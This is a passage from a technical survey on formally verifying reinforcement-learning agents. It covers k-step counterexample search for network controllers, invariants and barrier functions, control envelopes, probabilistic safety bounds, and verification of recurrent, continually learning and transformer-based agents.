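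Aurora's input is 30 numbers, the ten most recent values of each of three measurements of delay and packet delivery. The copies are easy to connect because each list of ten shifts by one place and gains a new entry at every step. The whiRL model does not constrain most of the new measurements, so the environment can respond in almost any way. A proof then covers a very wide range of networks, but a counterexample may require measurements that no real network would produce.

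Some requirements are that something good must eventually happen, such as Aurora raising its rate when conditions are excellent. To find a violation, whiRL searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without anything good happening on the way, because the agent could repeat that loop forever. A two-step loop is therefore enough to show an endless failure, but if whiRL finds no loop of up to ten steps, a longer one may still exist.

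| Agent | Requirement | Result with whiRL |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | does not leave its rate unchanged forever in excellent conditions | no violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | lowers its rate when packet loss is high | violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | does not hold or raise its rate forever while loss stays high | no violation up to k = 8 |
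| Pensieve | does not stay at the lowest quality when downloads are fast | violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | does not keep choosing higher quality when downloads are slow | no violation up to k = 8 |
| DeepRM | starts a waiting large job when all resources are free | proved |
| DeepRM | starts a waiting small job when half the resources are free | violated at k = 1 |
| DeepRM | starts no job when no resources are free (small and large jobs) | both versions violated at k = 1 |

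In the second row, Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum, then stays there although the network is idle. In Pensieve's counterexamples, the agent streams a whole short video at the lowest quality despite fast downloads. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect the reward causes this, because it penalises interruptions heavily and gives too little incentive to use spare capacity.

In the fourth row, queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 the tool was still running when it reached the 24-hour limit. Aurora has only 48 neurons, so nine copies have 432, which is fewer than the unicycle's controller has in one copy.

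Verily had produced similar results two years earlier with k = 2. One of four requirements held for DeepRM, and neither of two held for Pensieve. Kazak and colleagues also proved that Custard does not get stuck at one sending rate when it is the only sender on a link and conditions are steady. They traced some of DeepRM's bad decisions to inputs that exist only to make a picture of the cluster readable. Changing those inputs could change the decision even when the jobs and resources stayed the same.

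The verifier accepts only linear conditions, which was a problem for Pensieve because the speed of a download multiplied by its duration must equal the size of the video segment. The team therefore fixed the durations at chosen values and ran 160 separate queries for each requirement. These queries were enough to find violations, but they could not have proved the requirements because they left out all other durations.

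The results do not apply directly to the original systems. Both teams replaced the smooth activation functions in the congestion controllers with ReLUs and retrained the networks. They also point out that some of the systems include hand-written rules that override bad decisions.

### Work since whiRL

The requirements for Aurora contained somewhat arbitrary numbers. For example, conditions counted as excellent only if delay was at most 1% above its minimum. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that a tool should find the conditions under which a requirement holds. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes a tool that does part of this. It repeats a query with different numbers until it finds the strictest version that the network satisfies. Suppose the output should always be above 0. The tool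 might find that the network only guarantees an output above −5, and after more training, above −2. Developers can then see that training is going in the right direction, which they could not learn from a plain "no" each time.

Yang and colleagues feed these measurements back into training by adjusting the rewards. *Canopy* (2024) does something similar for congestion control. It calculates bounds on the controller's worst behaviour and includes them in the quantity that training minimises, so the controller learns both to satisfy the requirements and to perform well on average. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends whiRL with a search for invariants, which are sets of states that the loop never leaves. Finding them can remove the limit of k steps.

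*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) went back to single decisions but covered much wider ranges of inputs. Its tool, diffRL, also uses two copies of the network, but both represent the same moment. The second copy receives slightly different measurements, and diffRL checks whether the two copies' actions can differ in a way that the requirement forbids. For example, a small measurement error should not change Pensieve's choice by more than two quality levels. With six levels there are 36 pairs of choices, 12 of which break this rule. diffRL checks each of the 12 separately, and the requirement holds if none of them can occur.

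Such a proof covers every observation in the chosen range, regardless of what happened before, so it applies at every step of a run of any length if the observations stay in that range. But it only shows how the agent's decisions compare with each other, not what effects they have. Zangooei and colleagues note that a network that always chooses the same action would pass.

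## Can an agent be proved safe for unlimited time?

Some agents can be proved safe for unlimited time. The proof uses a set of safe states that includes every start state and shows that no single step from a state in the set leads outside it, so the agent stays safe however long it runs. The general problem is undecidable, so no method finds a proof for every safe agent. Researchers have found proofs for small controllers that drive cars, balance poles and advise pilots, but all of these proofs assume that the model of the environment is correct.

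### One check for every later step

A set that the closed loop never leaves is an *invariant*. A set S proves an agent safe if it meets three conditions:

1. Every start state is in S.
2. No unsafe state is in S.
3. From every state in S, the next state is also in S.

The agent starts in S. By the third condition, its next state is also in S, and so is every state after that. By the second condition, all of these states are safe.

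For the one-variable controller, S = [−1, 1] works. It contains every start state and none of the unsafe states, which have |x| > 2. From any x in S, the next state is x/2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and therefore in S. If the two output weights are swapped, the state 1 leads to 1.5, which is outside S, so the check correctly fails.

The check also fails for the good controller if the tool does not track how u depends on x, because the calculated next state then ranges over [−1.5, 1.5]. Changing the interval does not help, since the calculated range is always 1.5 times as wide as the starting interval.

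Splitting S at zero fixes this. If x is in [0, 1], then u is in [0, 0.5] and x − u is in [−0.5, 1]. The other half gives [−1, 0.5]. Both results lie in S, so two pieces are enough to show that x stays in S for unlimited time. Following the same controller step by step with plain intervals took 29 pieces for ten steps and 1,663 for twenty. The invariant check needs fewer pieces because it starts from the same set each time, so errors do not build up.

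Finding S is the hard part. For a car that must not hit the vehicle ahead, "the gap is greater than zero" is not an invariant, because a car one metre behind and closing at 10 metres per second meets that condition but will still crash. If the car can brake at B metres per second squared, it needs a gap of at least v²/(2B) metres to reduce a closing speed of v to zero, which is 10 metres for v = 10 and B = 5. S must exclude the states in which the car has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing.

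### Following the agent until nothing new appears

One way to find an invariant is to calculate reachable sets, as the tools for limited horizons do, until one lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones. Every step from that union then leads back into it, so the union is an invariant. If it contains no unsafe state, the agent is proved safe for unlimited time. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* introduced this method for neural network policies.

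For the halving controller with linear bounds, the tool would stop after one step, because [−0.5, 0.5] lies inside [−1, 1]. With plain intervals, the sets would grow until they included an unsafe state, and the tool would stop without determining whether the controller is safe. On other problems, it may never stop.

Whether the sets close depends on their shape. In the paper's cruise-control problem, the agent follows a lead car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Boxes bound each car's position separately but not the gap between them, so the gap soon appears to reach zero. Octagons also bound sums and differences of variables, including the gap. But they still bound the positions, and because both cars keep moving forward, each set lies further down the road than the last, so the sets never close. Bacci and colleagues therefore wrote a *template*, a list of the quantities to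 bound, that included the gap and the difference in speed but left out the agent's position.

For each quantity in the template, the tool solves an optimisation problem that describes the network and the environment together. It encodes ReLUs with 0-or-1 variables, as exact verifiers do. The team also tried analysing the network alone first, to find the ranges of observations that lead to each action, and then using those ranges to analyse the environment, but this separate analysis failed for every agent.

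The agents had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 for the bouncing ball, and the tool had 300 seconds for each.

| Environment | Proved safe | Steps until the sets closed (average) | Time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, with boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with measurement errors | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
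| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The measurement errors were at most 0.05 metres in the gap and 0.05 metres per second in the speed. With such errors, the tool could prove few agents safe. The paper concludes that few agents remain safe, but a proof can also fail for a safe agent if the calculated sets are too loose.

The proofs for the pole also cover less than the usual task. They show that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright but don't limit the cart's position, because the sets would not have closed with such a limit. On a real track, the cart might therefore roll off the end even while the pole stays balanced.

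### Guessing the set

A tool can also propose a set and use an ordinary verifier to check whether the system can leave it in one step. The verifier α,β-CROWN accepts boxes as inputs, but the invariant sets of a nonlinear system are rarely box-shaped. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) solves this with a nonlinear change of coordinates, so that the verifier can still work with a box.

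They train a second neural network that is invertible, so it can translate each state into new coordinates and back without loss. In the new coordinates, they fix a box around the origin. Training adjusts the translation until sample runs that start in the box stay in it for three steps. The samples include points on the box's surface and points that a search found to stray furthest. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether one step from anywhere in the box leads back into the box. If it does, translating the box back gives an invariant in the original coordinates, usually with curved sides. If training produces a bad guess, the verifier rejects it, so the guess cannot lead to a false proof.

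The method found an invariant for each of the 45 controllers in the test: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a pole on a cart and five for a simplified aircraft with six state variables. The aircraft controllers had 24 neurons each, and the others had 128. An earlier method by Yang, Dai and others found none, but it was designed to adjust the controller during the search, and in this test the controllers had to stay unchanged.

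The proved sets vary in usefulness. Their volumes were 3.7% to 150% of what experts had asked for with the pendulum and the pole, and 0.016% to 0.025% with the aircraft. The aircraft sets typically reach at least as far as the experts wanted in three of the six variables, and about 18% to 63% as far in the other three. But they contain only certain combinations of values, so an aircraft that started at random in the experts' box would almost never start inside the proved set.

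An invariant must also exclude every unsafe state to prove safety, and the evaluation did not check the sets against a particular unsafe region. If the variables are in their usual order, the typical set for the pole includes tilts of about 18 degrees, so it would not establish the 12-degree limit that Bacci and colleagues proved.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Control engineers often describe an invariant with a function that gives each state a number. A *barrier function* B separates the states that the agent can reach from the unsafe ones. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, state the conditions for an agent that acts in steps. For some constant λ greater than 0 and at most 1,

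- B(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s,
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s,
- B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ) B(s) for every state s, where s′ is the next state.

If B(s) ≤ 0, then the third condition implies that B(s′) ≤ 0. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an invariant, and none of them is unsafe.

For the halving controller, B(x) = |x| − 1 is a valid barrier function with λ = 0.5. B is at most 0 on [−1, 1] and greater than 1 in every unsafe state. The third condition requires |x|/2 − 1 ≤ |x|/2 − 0.5, which is always true. B is also a small neural network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

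A *Lyapunov function* V proves the stronger property that the agent approaches a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the agent arrives. For the halving controller, V(x) = |x| works. Even if V falls everywhere in some box, the agent might leave the box, because one of the variables can grow while V falls. Engineers therefore choose a level c low enough that all states with V ≤ c lie inside the box, and these states form an invariant.

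For complicated systems nobody can write down B or V by hand, so researchers train a neural network to represent it, using sample states, and pass the network to a verifier. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, they add that state to the samples and train again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to check the conditions with branch-and-bound. They combine the policy, the environment model and V into one formula, V(s) − V(s′), and the verifier tries to show that it is positive throughout a box of states. Branch-and-bound splits the box into pieces, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once.

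At the target, V stays at zero and cannot fall, so the tutorial allows a tolerance of one millionth. Over the 78 million steps of the congestion controller's ninety days, a millionth per step could add up to 78. The tutorial's sample code avoids this by requiring

V(s′) < 0.9 V(s) + 0.000001

so that V shrinks to about 0.00001 and stays there.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) describes verification as the main computational bottleneck, limited by the size of the network and the number of state variables. Its method bounds barrier networks with linear functions, which lets it handle larger networks than earlier tools could. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". The owner now has two networks to verify instead of one, but only has to check them over a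 single step.

### A safe envelope from control theory

For some tasks, control engineers already know which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that reuses this knowledge. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about programs that interact with physical processes described by differential equations. The method has three steps.

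1. An engineer writes a *control envelope*, which lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them, and proves in the logic that any controller that obeys it is safe forever. The proof uses an invariant.
2. A program turns the envelope into a formula that says whether a given action is permitted in a given state.
3. A verifier checks whether the network ever chooses a forbidden action in a state that belongs to the invariant.

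If the verifier finds no state in which the network chooses an action outside the envelope, the proof of safety for unlimited time applies to the network. The envelope proof covers the control loop and the physics for any network that stays within the envelope, so the verifier only has to check single decisions.

A simple envelope for cruise control shows what this question looks like. Suppose the controller acts at least every T seconds, and the car can accelerate at up to A and brake at B. Braking is always permitted. Accelerating is permitted if the car could still brake in time after T seconds of it:

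gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.1, the network may accelerate only if the gap exceeds 11.4 metres.

The formula contains the square of v, but ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a second tool, Mosaic. It replaces the curves with straight pieces, splits the query into linear ones, and checks every apparent counterexample against the original formula. For the aircraft problem below, a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion linear queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

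The main test was a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The set has one network for each previous piece of advice, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, 270 in total. Earlier work had proved an envelope for this task. The analysis covered the full range of inputs for an intruder in level flight, with relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet.

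| Previous advice | Result | Full analysis | First counterexample after | Faulty regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.5 h | 2 min | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.2 h | 5 min | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 h | 58 min | 5,360 |
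| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 h | 22 min | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 h | 83 min | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 h | 32 min | 7,846 |

In one of the counterexamples, the network's advice to the pilot switches from climbing to descending, and six seconds later the aircraft come dangerously close. Breaking an envelope does not always cause an accident, because an envelope may forbid harmless actions, but this case is a real failure that the pilot could have avoided.

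The two "safe" results apply only to a simplified model. The analysis left out the network's "clear of conflict" message, and when the team let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too.

In another test, the team trained a controller to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. The controller performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. The team says it found this only through verification. It also says the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time, which suggests that ordinary training seldom produces them.

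The final guarantee depends on two programs, a proof assistant for the envelope and a verifier for the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, describes establishing a trusted chain of evidence from one to the other as a central challenge. A bug in the verifier would undermine the guarantee even if the envelope proof were correct.

### When chance is involved

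An invariant can hold despite random errors if the errors are bounded. Suppose the halving controller receives x + δ instead of x, where δ is a measurement error. The next state is then (x − δ)/2. If x is in [−1, 1] and the error never exceeds 1 in size, the next state is also in [−1, 1], whatever the error's probabilities are.

With larger errors, an owner may be able to prove only a minimum probability that the agent stays safe. Zhi and colleagues do this with another kind of barrier function, B. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its *expected* value does not rise in any step from a safe state. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least 1 − B(s₀), where s₀ is the start state. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with 2 pence and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without going into debt, has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching a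 pound.

Suppose an agent's first manoeuvre fails with probability 2%, and the agent is safe forever if the manoeuvre succeeds. If B is 0.02 at the start, 1 after a failure and 0 after a success, its expected value after the manoeuvre is 0.02, the same as before. The agent therefore stays safe forever with probability at least 98%.

Now suppose that a small risk p remains at every step after the manoeuvre. The value b of B in that settled state must satisfy

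b ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × b

which simplifies to b ≥ 1. The guaranteed probability is 0, however small p is. This is not a weakness of the method. If the risk is at least p at every step, the chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − p)^T, which approaches zero as T grows. The agent can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the risk dies away. A risk that starts at 1% and halves at every step adds up to no more than 2%.

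An agent with zero probability of staying safe forever may still be acceptable in practice. Suppose the halving controller's measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. These errors have no upper limit, and even from x = 0, an error above 4 in size makes the next state unsafe. An error that large occurs about once in 800 trillion steps, so the controller will eventually fail. But at ten decisions a second, the chance that it fails within ninety days is only about 0.03%.

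For such agents, a limited horizon is the better question. One of the bounds from Zhi and colleagues allows the expected value of B to rise by up to c per step. With B at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of surviving T steps is at least

1 − B(s₀) − cT

If B(s₀) is 0.01 and c is one billionth, this guarantees about 91% over the 78 million steps.

The team tested its tool, UniQQ, on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and two other small control problems, with random errors of limited size. The tool first looks for a barrier function that rules out failure. If it finds none, it calculates bounds on the probability that the agent stays safe. In simulation, no agent proved safe with a barrier function failed. For two systems, the tool found a proof only after the team relaxed the conditions to look two steps ahead instead of one. Building a function for the lower bound on the probability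 took between 280 and 2,319 seconds. As the errors grew, the lower bounds on the probability of staying safe for unlimited time approached zero.

The published bounds are averages over 10,000 start states, so the guarantee for the worst start may be much lower. The paper also gives conditions for an upper bound on the probability of staying safe forever, but no function can meet them as printed. They require a function whose expected value grows at every step until the agent fails, but which is smaller in the unsafe states than at the start. The bound holds without the second requirement.

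### What the proof assumes about the environment

Each of these methods needs a model of the environment, and the proof is about that model. The usual way to allow for a model's errors is to add a disturbance, an unknown quantity with known limits. For the halving controller this gives

x′ = x/2 + c

If the disturbance c never exceeds 0.5 in size, [−1, 1] is still an invariant. The disturbance may be random, constant or chosen by an adversary, and it may depend on everything the agent has done. The proof uses only this bound, so it covers many causes that nobody has listed, such as a worn motor or a biased sensor.

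When the disturbance exceeds the assumed limits, the proof no longer applies, but the agent may still be safe. A steady push of 0.6 drives the state out of [−1, 1] and towards 1.2, well short of the unsafe region. A steady push of 1.1 takes it from 1 to 1.6, 1.9 and 2.05, which is unsafe. The proof for 0.5 cannot be used to tell these cases apart. Wider limits cover more disturbances but make proofs harder to find, which is why the number of cruise-control agents proved safe fell from 20 to five.

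Some changes do not fit into a small disturbance at all. Suppose the halving controller's measurements arrive three steps late, so that each correction is half of an old state:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − 0.5 x(t − 3)

If the controller starts after the state has been 1 for a while, the state swings to −1.25, then 1.5, then −1.78, and passes 2 at step 26. At ten decisions a second, the controller fails in under three seconds, with the same network and weights as in the proof. A congestion controller faces this kind of delay whenever a route gets longer. An owner can include the delay in the model by making the last few measurements part of the state, but only if they anticipate the delay.

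The cruise-control studies by Bacci et al. and Teuber et al. have a more obvious omission, because both assume that the car in front drives at a constant speed. Suppose both cars are travelling at 28 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and the lead car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Bacci et al.'s agent can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so the cars collide after about 2.2 seconds even if the agent reacts at once. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this emergency, which is the one a driver would worry about most.

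Even a simple model is easy to misstate. As printed, Bacci and colleagues' model starts the cars 30 to 50 metres apart, with the agent's car 8 metres per second faster than the lead car. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the agent's car closes the gap by 32 metres before it matches the lead car's speed, so an agent that starts 30 metres behind will crash whatever it does. No agent could be safe in that model, so the 20 proofs presumably used slightly different numbers.

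Song and colleagues also simplify time, proving that the state is in the invariant only at the moments when the controller acts. To cover the time in between, an engineer must calculate how far the state can stray between two actions and check that the invariant, enlarged by that distance, is still safe. Song and colleagues suggest skipping this step when the controller acts often enough, which is reasonable engineering but leaves a gap in the proof. VerSAILLE does not have this gap because its envelope proof works directly with the differential equations.

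When a system's equations aren't known well enough, a model can be learned from data. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) combines a hand-written model with a neural network that corrects it, and approximates the largest set of states within which some choice of actions can keep the system indefinitely. No policy could stay safe from a state outside that set, so the set is an upper limit on what any agent could achieve. But the result holds only for the learned model. If the training data contained no icy roads, the network's predictions for ice are guesses, and a proof that relies on them may not hold on real ice.

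## What changes when the agent has memory, keeps learning or is a language model?

Tools can verify short runs of an agent with memory, and occasionally runs of any length. An agent that keeps learning needs a new proof after every update, unless its weights stay within a range already verified. For an agent built on a large language model, proving things about the network itself is impractical, but the agent's owner can still prove some facts about what its tools allow it to do.

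### A decision that depends on the past

The congestion controller Aurora's only memory is the older measurements included in its inputs, which a verifier treats like any other inputs. A *recurrent* network keeps a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. This helps when a single observation leaves out something important. For example, one picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving.

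The one-variable controller can have a memory too. Let h start at 0, and let the controller calculate at each step

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5x, u = 0.5h′

The environment still subtracts the correction, so x′ = x − u. From x = 1, the memory rises to 0.5, the correction is 0.25 and the next state is 0.75. One step later the memory is 0.625 and the state is about 0.44. The state then overshoots zero slightly before settling at zero.

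Suppose the owner requires a positive correction whenever x is at least 0.5. To check this for a single decision, a verifier needs a range for h, and [−1, 1] seems reasonable because h averages past states between −1 and 1. With that range, the verifier finds a counterexample at h = −1 and x = 0.5, where the new memory is −0.25 and the correction is −0.125.

No run of this loop produces that combination, so the requirement holds. The memory gets close to −1 only if the state stays near −1 for many steps, which the controller prevents. States of 0.5 or more occur only at the first two decisions of a run, when h is zero or positive.

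Marzari and colleagues therefore consider only *feasible* hidden states, meaning those that a real history of interaction can produce. Given a policy f, an observation o and a set Y of forbidden outputs, they ask whether f(h, o) lies in Y for some feasible h. Verifiers have no test for feasibility, so they check a larger set of hidden states and report counterexamples that never occur. Even if they had such a test, calculating exactly which hidden states are unsafe would be at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle.

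Feasibility also depends on the environment. If an outside fault held the state near −1 for a while and then released it to 0.5, the memory would be close to −1 and the correction would point the wrong way. A proof about a single decision therefore needs a model of the environment when the policy has memory, which it would not need for a memoryless policy, unless the proof covers every hidden state, including those that never occur.

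### Unrolling the memory

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) calculate the hidden state from the start of the run, so they don't have to guess a range for it. They *unroll* the recurrent network into an ordinary one with a layer for each observation, and prove that both give the same output for every sequence of the chosen length. An optimiser then checks the unrolled network together with a model of the environment. The method is sound and complete for runs up to that length.

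The test case was a policy with 16 hidden units that balances a pendulum. The pendulum starts upright or up to 2.8 degrees to the right, at rest or moving right, and must not end up too far to the left. When the tool checked three steps with a limit of about 2.6 degrees, it found a failure. The pendulum started upright and at rest, and the agent kept pushing left without correcting itself.

How the unrolled network handles its inputs made a large difference. One version transforms all observations at the start and carries the results forward through the layers, while the other leaves each observation unchanged until the step that uses it. For eight steps and the loosest limit, the first version took 693 seconds and the second took 0.7. The second also needed only 4,970 variables, compared with 11,130 for the first.

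The longest run in the test was eight steps. A network unrolled for eight observations has no input for a ninth, so the result does not cover later steps.

An invariant can remove this limit, as it does for agents without memory, but it has to describe the hidden state as well as the environment. For the averaging controller, the square in which x and h both lie in [−1, 1] is an invariant. The new memory is the average of h and x, so it stays between −1 and 1. The new state is 0.75x − 0.25h, which also stays in that range. The controller is therefore safe for unlimited time. The square includes pairs that no run produces, such as h = −1 with x = 0.5, but here they don't invalidate the proof, because they also lead back into the square.

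Such a proof will not always exist. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some sequence of inputs makes its output reach a given threshold. Unlike the earlier result about loops, this one needs no environment that responds to the agent. A single hidden number is enough to store a whole history of zeros and ones if the network updates it by the rule

p′ = (p + bit) / 2

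After the bits 1, 0, 1, the value of p is 0.625, and no other three bits give this value. Two such numbers can record two texts, and the network can compare them, so it can encode a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. The player has several kinds of tile, each with one text on the top and another on the bottom, and must line up tiles so that the two rows match. With the tiles 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, the order first, third, second, third gives 101110011 in both rows. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. As with the simulated tape, the construction needs numbers of unlimited precision.

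### Every update makes a new program

An agent that keeps training after deployment keeps changing its weights. Swapping two weights was enough to make the halving controller unsafe, so a proof about an agent's weights does not cover them after further training changes them.

When further learning changes the network's weights, the owner has to repeat only the parts of the proof that depend on them. These are the bounds on the network's outputs, the reachable sets and the one-step check of an invariant. The specification and the model of the environment do not depend on the weights, so the owner can reuse them. The owner can also reuse a control envelope of the kind Teuber and colleagues use, because its proof holds for any network that obeys it. The old invariant is still a good first guess for the new network, so the owner may not have to search for another.

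A verifier can also save time by starting its check of an updated network from the case splits that worked for the old one, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) does. In the earlier example, proving a limit of 0.6 for a ramp that levels off at 0.5 required a split at x = 0. After a small update, the verifier can start with the two halves instead of first failing on the whole range. It still calculates new bounds for each half, so an outdated split may waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

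Some facts from earlier verification are riskier to reuse after the network's weights change. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that saves the combinations of neuron states it has ruled out and uses them in later queries about the same network. An update may make some of those combinations possible, so an owner could not simply copy the saved list to the updated network.

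*Differential verification* bounds how far apart the outputs of the old and new networks can be. Suppose the old network keeps the score for driving into an obstacle at least 0.01 below the best alternative, and no score differs by more than 0.004 between the networks. The new network then keeps a margin of at least 0.002, so the old proof and the bound together still rule out driving into the obstacle. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) classes this as an offline check, which an owner runs before switching networks. It lists methods that adapt a network while it is in use as offering no guarantee for an individual call.

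### A range of safe weights

The owner can also prove a whole range of weights safe before learning starts. Write the one-variable controller with two adjustable weights, a and b, which were both 0.5 in the original:

u = a ReLU(x) − b ReLU(−x)

A positive state is then multiplied by 1 − a at each step, and a negative one by 1 − b. As long as both weights lie in [0, 2], neither factor exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the state never leaves [−1, 1]. If a training update would raise a to 2.3, the owner sets it to 2 instead, and the proof still holds.

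*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses this idea with an interval for each weight. One reachable set then covers every network whose weights stay inside the intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, and if the intervals are too wide, the proof fails.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest such range they can certify. They call this range a *locally invariant domain*, meaning a connected region around the current weights in which every network meets the requirement. A region containing only the current weights would qualify but allow no learning. Finding the largest region exactly is intractable, so the method looks for boxes and zonotopes. If an update moves the weights outside the region, the method moves them back in. The guarantee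 holds whatever data the network learns from, even if an attacker chose the data, but it does not ensure that the network learns anything useful.

The certified region usually leaves out some safe controllers. For example, the controller with a = 2.5 and b = 1 is safe even though a lies outside [0, 2], since the state goes from 1 to −1.5 and then to 0.

Further requirements shrink the region. If the owner also wants the state to shrink by at least half, both weights have to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. When the network learns several tasks in turn, the weights have to stay in the overlap of all the regions, which can only get smaller. An agent that collects requirements for years might have little room left to learn. If data from the old tasks is still available, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can calculate one joint region instead of using the overlap.

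Their experiments covered image classification, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to new languages. The model had to keep a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks. Since they measure accuracy on a finite sample, the guarantee about new examples holds only with a certain probability.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning. It starts from a safe policy for a *source task*, certifies a region of weights around it, and clips each weight back into the region after every update. The guarantee is for the source task, but owners often want an agent to adapt because conditions have changed.

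The one-variable controller shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the environment starts responding three times as strongly, so that x′ = x − 3u. The original weights are still safe because they multiply the state by −0.5 at each step. Training then moves both weights to 1, which the certificate allows because it is well inside the certified range. The factor becomes −2, and the state grows in size at each step, from 1 to −2 to 4.

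The owner could certify the region for many environments at once. If the response strength k can be anywhere from 0 to 4, both weights have to stay in [0, 0.5]. The original controller is at the edge of that range, so it could only learn to react more weakly.

### Attention and a growing context

A language model reads a *context*, a sequence of words and word fragments called tokens, and produces the next token. When the model works as an agent, its actions and their results are added to the context, so the context keeps growing and serves as the agent's memory.

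Most of these models are *transformers*, whose central component is *attention*. To process one position, an attention head calculates a *query* for it, and a *key* and a *value* for each position in the context. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score, aᵢ. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(aₙ))

The output of the head is the average of the values, using these weights.

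Suppose one token carries an important instruction and has an attention score of 2, while all other tokens score 0. The instruction gets 79% of the attention weight in a context of three tokens, but only 7% in a context of 100. A trained model can compensate, since it has many heads and the scores also depend on the context. But a bound verified for one context length may not hold for another.

Marzari and colleagues describe two obstacles for verifiers. The first is that attention is not piecewise linear, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies an exponential. The second is that the input history has no fixed length. The transformers in the 2026 verification contest avoided the second obstacle because they classify images of a fixed size. They were also tiny compared with a language model, but the winning tool still could not settle all the queries.

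### What can be decided about a transformer

An owner might ask whether any context makes the model call a tool that deletes files. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the general form of this question, whether there is any input that a given transformer accepts. Their transformers make one pass over the input and do not generate text.

| Restriction | Difficulty |
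|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| Precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length | undecidable |
| Limit on the length, written in unary | NP-complete |
| Limit on the length, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Numbers of fixed size | decidable but NEXP-hard |

The pattern resembles the one for control loops, with the length of the context in place of the number of steps.

The undecidable cases in the table rely on fairly elaborate position information, which the transformer receives with each token. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) found in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that two attention layers are enough for undecidability without any such information. They use Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can answer this for every equation. In the transformer version, the number of times each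 token occurs represents the value of a variable.

Two attention layers can multiply such counts. In a context of ten tokens with three a's and five b's, a first layer that gives every token the same weight calculates the share of a's, 0.3, at every position. ReLUs keep that number at the five b's and replace it with 0 everywhere else. The second layer averages again and gets 5 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.15, which is 3 × 5 divided by 100.

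*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that the question is still open for one softmax layer. It studies the opposite task of certifying that a given output never occurs for a bounded set of inputs. This task is co-NP-complete with two attention layers and limited-precision numbers. As with ReLU networks, a single input proves that the output can occur, but there may be no short proof that it never does.

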